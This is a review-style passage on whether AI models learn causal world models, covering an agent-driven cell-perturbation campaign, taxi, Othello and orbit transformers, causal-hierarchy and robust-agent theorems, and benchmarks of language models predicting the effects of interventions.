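One entry came largely from AI agents, guided by a researcher and a small team of developers. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe how the system, built on several language models, ran 4,550 experiments in 34 days for about $7,703.

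The first useful entry averaged the responses measured in related public cell lines and scored 0.108. The agents then gave more weight to the lines most similar to the target, predicted the size of each response separately from its direction, and enlarged the part specific to each gene. Their final entry scored 0.2342 in the validation round, where the median was 0.071. It scored 0.2199 on the three cell lines of the final round, ranking 102nd of 807 teams. The small drop suggests that the agents' methods worked on new lines and were not merely tuned to the validation lines.

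The agents nearly tuned it to the wrong target. The contest allowed only two validation entries a day, so they scored most of their ideas on a substitute test that used held-out public data. At first, its scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with the official ones, and one early improvement was six times larger on the substitute than in the official scoring. The agents revised the substitute whenever the two disagreed, and later versions reached a correlation of up to 0.88.

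The largest single gain began when the human researcher noticed that one of the six metrics was zero in every entry. The official grader gave zero for any error above a fixed threshold, so the agents could not tell whether they were getting closer to it. Once the system tracked the error directly, the official score rose by 0.045. Wang and colleagues concluded that the researcher helped more by interpreting results than by proposing methods, and that a few short messages a day were enough.

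### Which data help

Deep models may do better when they train on what is specific to each intervention. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, by Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), describes a Google DeepMind language model that learns deviations from the average response instead of the whole response. The model trained on 564 million cell profiles, then on 15,905 alterations and drug treatments across 235 cell lines. In 32 held-out settings, it recovered 49% of the achievable signal on one measure of gene changes, compared with 33% for predicting the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

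The researchers also used CellGemma to look for drugs that increase the amount of a protein on thyroid-cancer cells, so that engineered immune cells could find and kill them. The model screened 15,000 compounds on a computer. Laboratory tests of compounds absent from its training data found some that raised the protein and improved the killing, though the effects varied between cell lines. This task only requires a model to put some good candidates near the top of a list, which is much easier than predicting every gene correctly.

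CellGemma had both more data and more varied data than most earlier models, and a different training target, so its success doesn't show which of these mattered most. Other studies separate them better. Huang and colleagues kept the same test genes and trained on between 10% and 100% of the available RPE1 knockdowns. The gain over the average response grew as they added genes. They argue that this happens because a larger set is more likely to include a gene similar to the one in the test, and they give a limit on the error of a simple method that copies the response of the nearest known gene:

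expected squared error ≤ L²δ² + v

δ is the distance from the new gene to the nearest known gene, measured using descriptions based on their proteins. L is the most that responses can differ per unit of distance, and v is the error in the measured response. Repeating experiments on the same genes reduces v but not δ, and adding distant genes changes neither. If L is large, genes with similar proteins can have very different effects, so even a small δ is of little use.

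Adding more varied data can also make predictions worse. Mao and colleagues trained models on data from several studies to predict the effects of knockdowns in a separate study of K562 cells. Adding one data set improved all six metrics they show, on average, while adding another from the same earlier study made all six worse. Laboratories differ in their methods and in the genes they measure, and a model can learn these differences as if they were biological, much as the X-ray networks learned to recognise hospitals. After Mao and colleagues used control cells to align the studies, the models predicted the right direction of change 61–63% of the time, up from 57%.

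The contest results support this but don't settle it. Illumina (2026) credits its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, which includes knockdowns in more than 200 cell lines, and its lead over second place was five times the gap between second and seventh. But FlowState came second using only public data, after carefully converting 222 data sets from 128 studies to a common format.

A few measurements in the new cell type may help more than any of this. Sharma and Zelezniak's linear model starts from a gene's average effect in other cell lines and can use as few as ten knockdowns in the new line to learn how its responses differ. This doesn't help with cells that nobody can alter, for which the models still mostly predict what other cells would do.

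Kim, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PertReason*, found that language models sometimes correctly predicted whether a gene's activity would rise or fall but gave a wrong biological explanation, describing a chain of causes that would have had the opposite effect.

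## Navigation and orbit models that predict well without the right picture of the world

A model can predict correctly from a wrong picture of the underlying process, as some language models did with genes. This is hard to check in biology because nobody knows the full mechanism. Researchers have therefore used small worlds with known rules, such as a street map, a board game and a planet circling a sun. There they can compare the truth with a network's world model, which is its internal representation of states and of how actions change them.

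### A street map learned from taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues used data on real taxi rides to generate routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. Without showing them the map, they then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes under varying traffic, and one from random walks.

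All three networks did very well on the usual tests. The turn they rated most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination.

Legal moves are weak evidence of a good world model, though. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

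A stricter test uses two different routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination. The same onward routes are legal after both, so a network that tracks its position should accept the same continuations. The random-walk network passed for 50% of the positions tested, the shortest-route network for 10%, and the varying-traffic network for 5%.

The researchers also drew the map that a network's routes implied. They had the network produce routes for 6,400 random pairs of points. They then placed all the intersections at their real positions, with no streets between them, and followed each route turn by turn. If a turn matched a real street, they drew that street. If it didn't, they added a street in the stated direction, leading to the nearby intersection that let the rest of the route continue longest. They limited the length of the added streets and the number that could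 meet at an intersection.

The map from the random-walk network had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others as flyovers. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random errors would not have produced the network's map.

In a final test, the researchers forced the networks off their chosen routes. At each step, there was some chance that they would replace the network's turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid.

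| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest routes | Varying traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| 1% | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| 10% | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 74 |

The test closed no streets, so forced turns were the only disturbance. The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 steps, so with a 1% chance of a forced turn at each step, about a third of such routes would contain at least one. About a third of the routes failed, so one forced turn was apparently enough to ruin most of the routes where it happened.

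However, the impossible map came from the random-walk network, which handled occasional detours almost perfectly, something a network with such a bad map should not have been able to do.

### Internal maps in Othello and in the taxi network

Experiments with the board game Othello had already suggested that networks can form a usable picture of a world they never see. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules, and it learned to make legal moves. They then trained probes, small models that take another network's internal activity as input, and the probes could predict what was on each square.

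A probe may find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues edited the network's activity to match a different board. In certain situations, its moves changed to fit the edited board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that the network represents the board more simply than it had seemed to. It records each square as empty, "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, instead of as black or white.

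Vafa and colleagues tested two of the original Othello networks. When different openings led to the same board, the network trained on synthetic games almost always accepted the same continuations, scoring 0.98 out of 1. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00. When the researchers replaced 10% of each network's moves with random legal ones, the network trained on synthetic games still produced legal games 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the other.

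In both the taxi and the Othello experiments, the networks trained on varied data did better. Random walks include turns that no sensible driver would take, so they include the possible turns almost everywhere, while shortest routes and expert games cover a narrow set of situations. Network size does not explain the taxi results, because the varying-traffic network was as large as the random-walk network. However, the varying-traffic network had only a third as many training routes, so the amount of data may also have mattered.

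Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, recorded the taxi networks' average internal activity at each intersection and used these averages to identify the taxi's position on new routes. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk network, but for only 12.7% in the shortest-route network.

They also edited the random-walk network's activity to match a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from that intersection, compared with 8% when they used the pattern of a random intersection. They could also predict with 89.2% accuracy, from the network's activity during a ride, which intersection a legal turn led to.

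So the network that produced the impossible map contained a largely accurate one, and its main problem was losing track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. When the pattern for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another can become stronger, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal there but not at the current one. This happened most when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination, which is very rare in the training data. In the map-drawing test, origin and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training.

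When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a test that forced the least likely legal turn three-quarters of the time, success rose from 63.1% to only 71.9%.

A network with a bad map and one that gets lost on a good map would seem much the same to a passenger, but they need different remedies. The random-walk network might need only longer routes in its training data, while the shortest-route network first needs data that cover the rest of the city.

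### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict the planets' positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

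Researchers trained a transformer on ten million sequences from simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions in new systems had an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then used an "inductive bias probe", which shows how a network generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples.

Under Newton's laws, a planet's future path depends only on the current state: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 data sets of 100 examples each, and in each set the answer was a different simple function of that state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each set, then had every copy make predictions for the same new orbits.

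If the network generalises from the state, each copy should make similar predictions for orbits in nearly the same state, and usually different predictions for orbits in different states. Instead, the predictions were often similar for very different states and different for very similar ones.

A more direct test used the force of gravity between a planet and its sun:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not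 depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true state gave the correct law every time.

The odd formulas show that the network's predictions did not follow a single law. They are not necessarily rules that the network follows, because a formula search will return some formula for any set of bad predictions.

The probe gave a similar result for Othello. A transformer trained to predict moves generalised no better to new tasks about the board than an untrained one. When the researchers fine-tuned another type of network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves. Training a network to predict the next move strongly rewards it for tracking which moves are legal, but rewards it less for distinguishing between boards that allow the same moves.

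This result is consistent with the earlier Othello edits. Those edits showed that a network can use an internal board for the task it was trained on. The probe tests whether the network builds on that board when it learns something else. The taxi network shows that a good internal map can still fail on unusual routes. A claim that a network "has a world model" should therefore specify the task and the conditions.

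In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found reasons for the orbit network's failure in its design. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. Its internal picture of space was still rough after training, and calculating gravity requires accurate distances.

Liu and colleagues gave a new network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up. When the network could use the last 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two, they could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999). Two positions give the planet's location and velocity, which are enough to apply Newton's laws,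 but they make it hard to fit an ellipse.

The network with the longer memory was more accurate at predicting positions further ahead, so a developer who picked the best predictor would have chosen the network that learned ellipses over the one that learned forces. The two approaches give different predictions when physical conditions change. For example, if a planet is moving in a circle and its sun suddenly loses half its mass, continuing the curve gives the same circle, but Newton's law with the new mass shows that the planet will barely escape. Liu and colleagues expect a network that has learned forces to handle unfamiliar cases better, but they did not test this.

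Their setting was also easier than the original because every sun had the same mass. They limited the memory to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, so the helpful assumption came from the researchers, as it did with the network that received sin x and cos x.

### What observations leave open

Better design can't help if the data are compatible with several mechanisms. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that this is the normal situation. The theorem concerns three levels of question: what tends to occur together, what would happen if somebody intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case if somebody had acted differently. For almost every possible mechanism, answers at one level do not settle all the questions at the next. "Almost every" here means that a mechanism picked at random has zero probability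 of being an exception.

Suppose a lever is up half the time, and a lamp is on exactly when the lever is up. In one world, the lever controls the lamp. In another, a hidden motor controls both. The records are identical, and in both worlds

P(lamp on | lever up) = 1

But if somebody pushes the lever up by hand, P(lamp on | do(lever up)) is 1 in the first world and 0.5 in the second. We could tell which world we are in by pushing the lever a few times, but not by collecting a million more records.

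Under the theorem, we can still use observations to answer a question about an intervention if we add assumptions about the mechanism, as with the soil on the invented farm. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) makes the same point about world models trained only to predict what comes next.

*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) gives conditions under which ordinary prediction shows the effect of an action for a robot that learns from recorded actions. The two main conditions are that the records include every common cause of action and outcome, and that the robot has tried each action in similar situations. Random walks come much closer to meeting the second condition than shortest routes, which contain no examples of a taxi recovering from a bad turn.

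Even then, the records show only averages. Suppose two ways of gripping a cup each work half the time. They may succeed and fail in the same situations, so switching grips would never change the outcome. Or each may work exactly when the other fails, so switching would always reverse the outcome. The records would look the same in both cases because the robot can try only one grip on each attempt.

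### Agents whose choices reveal a causal model

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) start instead from an agent that already copes well with change and work out what it must have learned. The agent makes a decision after the environment has shifted, and the possible shifts include interventions on any of the variables that matter and random mixtures of those interventions. If the agent does nearly as well as possible under all of them, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its success. The model is more accurate the closer the agent comes to the best possible results.

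An invented taxi driver shows how the reconstruction works. The driver chooses between a bridge, which takes 10 minutes when clear and 40 when jammed, and a tunnel, which always takes 25. The bridge is faster on average if the chance of a jam is below 50%. To find out how closing a lane affects traffic, we tell the driver that the city will close the lane with probability q and will otherwise keep the bridge clear. As we raise q, the driver switches to the tunnel at q = 0.625. At that point

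q × P(jam | do(close lane)) = 0.5

so the chance of a jam after a lane closure is 0.5 / 0.625 = 80%. If we know only that the driver's choices are within a minute of the best average time, the same method gives an answer between 75% and 86%.

The proof depends on two assumptions, and the example satisfies both. The agent's decision must not affect the outcome through other parts of the environment, so the driver's own car can't cause the jam. The best decision must also depend on the environment, which rules out a driver with a five-minute tunnel who would never switch. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that extends the result to agents whose decisions do affect the outcome through the environment.

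The theorem does not imply that a model with good scores on held-out data has learned causes, and an agent that copes with only a few shifts may not need a causal model. It also doesn't show that the agent stores the causal model in a readable form or plans with it, since the reconstruction uses only the agent's choices. The theorem covers only shifts in a fixed set of variables, so it doesn't apply to changes that introduce new ones. Together with the causal hierarchy theorem, it suggests that the agents it covers usually can't learn their causal models from observation alone.

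Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that pursue many goals, some of which take many steps. They assume an environment with a finite number of fully visible states, each reachable from every other, and rules that never change. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then reveal the probability p that a given action in a given state leads to a given result, with an error of at most

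√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that both involve repeating an action many times. In one, the result must occur at most r times, and in the other, more than r times. The value of r at which the agent switches goals reveals its implied estimate of p, the probability of the result. If p is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the estimate's error is at most 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. This guarantee doesn't extend to agents that pursue only one-step goals. In an experiment, the reconstructed model improved as agents handled longer goals, even when they failed the theorem's strict requirement on some goals.

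The result covers what the agent's behaviour implies about its own actions under the present rules, not what would happen if the rules changed. The shortest-route taxi network is consistent with both theorems because each requires general competence, and the network succeeded only on undisturbed routes.

### Training on the effects of actions

Changing what a network must predict can improve its world model, even with the same data. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next item in the sequence (*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*). Beckmann and colleagues compared two random-walk taxi networks of the same size, with and without the extra prediction task. With it, they could read the destination of 94.8% of turns from the network, up from 81.9%. Success on their harsh detour test barely changed,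 at 78.5% compared with 77.5%.

Another approach is to add interventions to the training data. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, save the complete state of a simulator and run it forward twice, once with an action and once with a reference action, such as doing nothing. Everything else is identical, including the random noise, so any difference between the two futures is an effect of the action. The network learns to predict this difference:

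Δz = z(action) − z(reference)

Here z is the network's internal description of the future scene. Resani and Shi compared the method with a control network that trained on the same simulated futures but never learned to predict the difference between them.

On Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a block, the method reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4%, measured in the networks' internal descriptions. The error fell by 13.5% when it was measured by how far the block moved and both training and testing used natural sequences of actions. But in another test, the method gave no gain on the cases in which the block moved.

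In a second simulation, a robot finger pushed a block whose mass and friction changed after training. The method's error in predicting effects was about 20% lower than the control's, but its error in predicting what would happen next was more than 50% higher. Fine-tuning an existing network with the method avoided this increase and still reduced the error in predicting effects by about 13%.

The method needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, which is impossible in the real world, and each training pair takes two runs. Better predictions of effects also did not lead to better plans. When Resani and Shi added the method to an existing planner, the planner's success rate changed by no more than three percentage points.

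In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) report better results for language-model agents that use separate tools, such as payment and delivery services. Their system, CausalCompose, records what changes in other tools after each action and keeps the links that recur. Before each action, it checks whether the prerequisites are met and predicts the consequences. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in a simulated household and in two customer-service tests.

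| World model | Household | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 38 | 18 |
| Learned from sequences of events | 37 | 33 | 33 |
| True causal links supplied | 43 | 52 | 24 |
| CausalCompose | 50 | 55 | 39 |

In two of the three tests, agents did worse with a world model learned from sequences than with no world model. In the household test, CausalCompose's lead over having no world model was about ten of 134 tasks, which could be due to chance. Song and Cai advise against treating results without confidence intervals as precise rankings.

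CausalCompose added little to the running costs. A retail task cost 1.19 cents, compared with 1.12 for the sequence model, and a household task cost slightly less than before. Building the causal links from 140 records cost 4.5 cents.

Song and Cai ran simulations with a hidden common cause. As that cause became stronger, the sequence model's error grew from 0.04 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the correct links stayed at 0.04. This advantage was about half as large when the agent's recorded actions gave good clues to the hidden cause.

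The household and airline results show that supplying the true links was not enough for good decisions. In another customer-service test, an agent had the true links throughout, and highlighting its current goal raised its success rate from 45% to 75%.

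## Language models asked what would happen if something were changed

Someone who asks a language model about a policy usually wants to know what difference the policy would make. Forecasting contests mostly test an easier task, predicting what will happen next. The best AI systems now do this about as well as the best human forecasters, so researchers have started testing whether these systems can also predict the effects of interventions.

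### Forecasting contests

*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, September 2026) reported the first win by an AI in the Metaculus Cup, a contest in which people and machines compete to forecast a wide variety of events.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

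The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using a different test. This conclusion is less certain because the institute last collected forecasts from its human experts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those forecasts.

According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, but AI then solved one.

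Alexander also separates ordinary forecasts from two harder kinds. One is conditional, such as how likely a bad economy is in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election, and the other is causal, such as whether their victory would make the economy worse. The answers can differ because a bad economy in 2026 might both help the Democrats win and last into 2027. Good soil distorted the fertiliser forecast in the same way.

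About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Causal questions are even harder to test because, after an election for example, nobody can observe what would have happened if the other candidate had won.

### Editing a saved game

Researchers can avoid this problem by using a computer game, because they can save it, change one thing and play on from the same moment as often as they like. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *CivWorldBench* with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technologies, trade and fight. They generated 475 game worlds, each with three to ten civilisations run by the game's own software, and picked four moments in each world.

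For each moment, a language model received reports on three stages of the game so far, usually 40 turns apart, with a summary of events in between. It then answered questions at three levels:

- Forecast questions asked what would happen if the game simply continued, such as how many cities a civilisation would have.
- Hidden-state questions asked about things missing from the reports, such as which civilisation was most aggressive or how often disasters struck.
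- Intervention questions described a change to the saved game, such as extra gold, destroyed cities or a more aggressive civilisation, and asked for new forecasts.

Li and colleagues ran each saved game with and without the change. They had first modified the software, because several personality traits had little or no effect on play in the standard version. A model with accurate information about the standard game could therefore have been wrong about the modified one.

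They scored the predicted effects with a measure called capture:

C = 1 − Σ|d̂ − d| / Σ|d|

Here d is the real effect, meaning the outcome with the edit minus the outcome without it. The predicted effect, d̂, is the model's forecast with the edit minus its forecast without it. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting no effect scores 0.

Suppose the researchers make a civilisation more eager to expand in three saved games, and a model predicts how many cities this will add.

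| Saved game | Real effect | Predicted effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +5 | 3 |
| B | +1 | +2 | 1 |
| C | −1 | +1 | 2 |

Ignoring signs, the errors add up to 6 and the real effects to 4, so capture is 1 − 6/4 = −0.5. The model got the direction right in two games out of three, but its total error was larger than if it had predicted no effect in every game. In game A, its prediction had the right sign but was more than twice the real effect, so predicting no effect would have been more accurate.

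The actual results are similar to this example. The table shows five of the eleven models in the main test, where the reports covered every civilisation. In the first column, a score of 0 means no better than extending the recent trend, and 1 means perfect.

| Model | Forecasts of quantities | Right direction of effect | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 65% | −0.08 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 57% | −0.25 |
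| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 61% | −0.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 63% | −0.60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.03 | 57% | −0.65 |
| Expert set-up | 0.37 | 76% | +0.13 |

Ten of the eleven models got the direction right more often than chance. The exception, Nemotron 3 Ultra, gave many unusable answers, which counted as wrong. Yet all eleven capture scores were below zero, and ten were −0.25 or lower, even though the score leaves out cases in which the edit changed nothing and predicting no effect would have been exactly right.

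Part of the error was unavoidable because an edited game also draws different random numbers as it continues, so two runs can drift apart for reasons unrelated to the edit. Li and colleagues estimate that somebody who knew each edit's true effect would score about +0.39. But randomness can't explain a score below zero, because any model could have avoided one by predicting no effect.

A model's skill at ordinary forecasting was a rough guide to its performance on the other measures. GLM-5.3 forecast quantities about as well as the expert set-up but ranked the civilisations' personalities no better than chance. However, the three models that forecast quantities best came first, second and fifth on capture.

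A second set of worlds had different rules, map sizes and difficulty levels. Capture fell only slightly for Claude Opus 5 (to −0.10) and GLM-5.3 (to −0.33), and rose to −0.24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a third test, where the reports showed only what one civilisation could see, Claude Opus 5 reached +0.01, the only positive score by any of the eleven models in any test.

### The placebo edits

To find out why the predictions were so poor, Li and colleagues also asked about placebo edits, which resembled the real ones but should have made little difference. For instance, a real edit to a civilisation's personality raised a trait by 90 points, while the placebo raised it by 3.

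The models' forecasts moved about as much after a placebo as after a real edit. On the scoring scale, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts moved by an average of 0.17 in both cases, and Claude Opus 5's by 0.07 after real edits and 0.06 after placebos. Li and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to being told that something has changed.

Another, simpler cause may be that a language model can give somewhat different answers to the same question. The predicted effect is the difference between two separate answers, so any such variation would count as an effect, for real edits and placebos alike. The experiment doesn't separate this variation from overreaction. Either would be equally misleading to a user who compares one answer with a policy in place and one without it.

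Shrinking every prediction by the same factor would not be enough to fix this. In the main test, 17% to 35% of the predictions that got the direction right were more than twice the real effect, depending on the model, but many others were less than half of it.

### A manual, some notes and a simulator

The expert set-up in the table gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same reports, along with a manual covering the game's rules, the logic of its computer players and patterns from 447 other worlds. It also let the model do calculations in Python and keep working notes. Capture rose from −0.60 to +0.13, so the model could make useful predictions from the reports when it had the right knowledge and tools.

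The expert set-up also predicted more often that nothing would happen. It did so in 59 of 176 cases in the main test, compared with 16 for GPT-5.6 Sol on its own.

Smaller amounts of help had mixed effects. Li and colleagues gave three models a short explanation of how each type of edit works in the game. In the main test, this improved one model's capture and worsened that of the other two, though each comparison used only about 50 predictions. In a separate comparison, notes on three practice games raised the capture of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one of the two models that got worse, from −0.51 to −0.28. The notes improved its predictions for placebo edits just as much, so it had probably learned more about the game in general than about the effects of interventions.

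In another experiment, the models had to write a program that simulated the game. The researchers ran each program 50 times with different random numbers and used the spread of results as the forecast. A model could revise its program after checking it against earlier stages of the same game.

Writing a simulator helped only GPT-5.6 Sol, whose capture rose from −0.53 to −0.24, averaged over worlds with the usual and the altered rules. Capture fell for the other four models, and Kimi K3's fell from −0.36 to −0.54. Nearly all of their programs ran without errors, so the programs probably made wrong assumptions about the game. Writing a simulator forces a model to state a mechanism, which helps only if the mechanism is roughly right. Even GPT-5.6 Sol made worse ordinary forecasts this way, and Li and colleagues tested it at only 30 moments.

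Stronger models may do better. GPT-6 Astra, which Li and colleagues tested at 60 moments, scored 36.6 on the benchmark's overall index, compared with 29.5 for Claude Opus 5. That index also counts ordinary forecasts and hidden-state questions, so the higher score may not come from better predictions of interventions.

Another limit is that Freeciv is a game played by programs. Models that scored well on the overall index also tended to do well in real forecasting contests, but each comparison covered only four to six models, and the contests don't test interventions.

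### A vaccine in a simulated epidemic

Language models have done better with a more familiar intervention. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used a program that simulates how a disease spreads among 5,000 people. The researchers gave the models a report on the first 20 days of an epidemic and told them that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21 that cut the risk of infection at each exposure by 95%. The models forecast the number of new infections by day 40 and day 60, and the researchers checked the forecasts against 1,000 simulated epidemics for each question.

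All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, but that baseline is easy to beat because anyone would expect such a vaccine to prevent many infections. The errors were largest when 25% of people were vaccinated and smallest at 90%. This pattern would fit models that can describe what a vaccine does but are poor at calculating how much it would slow the epidemic. When nearly everyone is protected, "very few new infections" is a good answer and needs little calculation.

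Forecasts for the case without a vaccine also suggest that the language models were poor at the calculation. Only seven of 24 beat SIR, a standard epidemic model that tracks how people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. The SIR forecast used only information in the report, so the language models could in principle have done the same calculation.

These scores can't be compared with capture. Lee and colleagues scored the forecast of what would happen with the vaccine, while Li and colleagues scored the difference between two forecasts. A model could do fairly well on the first measure and badly on the second.

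Lee and colleagues also used Freeciv, but they asked conditional questions. They gave the models a true fact about a game's future and asked them to revise an earlier forecast. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged how far to move so badly that, on average, the revised forecasts were no better than the originals.

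At least one of the errors in the game, setting the 75th percentile too low, also occurs with real data. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile no more than a quarter of the time. In Freeciv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded it 56% of the time. When Lee and colleagues asked for forecasts of historical measles cases in American states, outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded it 82% of the time.

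### Predicting the results of social experiments

The most encouraging evidence comes from experiments on people. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants in the United States. In a typical survey experiment, some participants read one message, others read another, and all answer the same questions. Because the researchers assign the messages, the difference in answers measures the effect of an intervention.

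Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how a range of Americans would respond to each version, then compared the average simulated answers. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real ones and were at least as good as human forecasters' predictions.

Hewitt and colleagues report that GPT-4's accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data. The later published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, adds that GPT-4's training data ended before many of the studies came out. Recall of published results is therefore not the main explanation for its accuracy. The questions were still familiar in a broader sense, because the training data must have included a great deal of writing about how Americans react to political and social messages.

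Other researchers disguise events to keep models from recalling them. *SocietyBench* (2026) changes the names and dates in five real events, including a public controversy and a trade dispute, before asking models what happened next. It calls the disguised versions "counterfactual" worlds, but the course of events is unchanged, so it tests ordinary forecasting.

A correlation of 0.85 is compatible with captures below zero because correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, and a model predicts 3, 6 and 12. The correlation is 1, but the errors add up to 14 and the real effects to 7, so capture is −1. Google's flu estimates also combined a high correlation with large errors in size.

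Researchers could correct the model in this example by dividing its predictions by three, once a few real experiments had revealed the factor. The errors in CivWorldBench were less regular, so they would need a correction that depends on the situation.

Results also vary with the kind of experiment. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested an automated method on 276 field experiments, which study people's behaviour in everyday settings. The method predicted the outcome correctly 78% of the time, but was less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so recall is a more serious worry here than with unpublished surveys.

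Researchers often check simulated participants by seeing whether their answers resemble those of real people. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that this resemblance was only weakly related to how accurately the simulations predicted treatment effects. Choosing the models and prompts with the most realistic answers could even make those predictions less accurate. For example, a simulation can reproduce what people think about exercise without accurately predicting how much a reminder would change their minds.

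The gap was larger for behaviour than for attitudes, and governments usually care more about behaviour. Li and Ji suggest that the models infer what people will do from what they say. If a message makes people more favourable to exercise, a model may predict that they will exercise more, though many will not.

Drug trials allow a more direct check of whether a prediction depends on the treatment. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) swapped the two groups in the description of each trial, which should reverse the predicted effect. The prediction reversed in 86% of 742 comparisons for language models, but in only 7% for a simpler model that mostly ignored word order. Replacing the drug with an unrelated one, such as an allergy medicine in trials for heart disease or diabetes, also shrank the predicted effect. The language models were therefore responding to the treatment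 and not only to the type of trial, though the smaller ones had barely detectable skill.

### Choosing a policy with predicted effects

For policy questions, the experiments on people and the simulated worlds together support some trust in the predicted direction of an effect, especially when the intervention resembles ones that people have often written about. They support much less trust in the predicted size, and many decisions depend on size. For example, a city might fund a training scheme only if it raises employment by at least 2 percentage points. If a model predicts a rise of 3 points and the true figure is 1, the direction is right, but the city would fund a scheme that doesn't meet its threshold.

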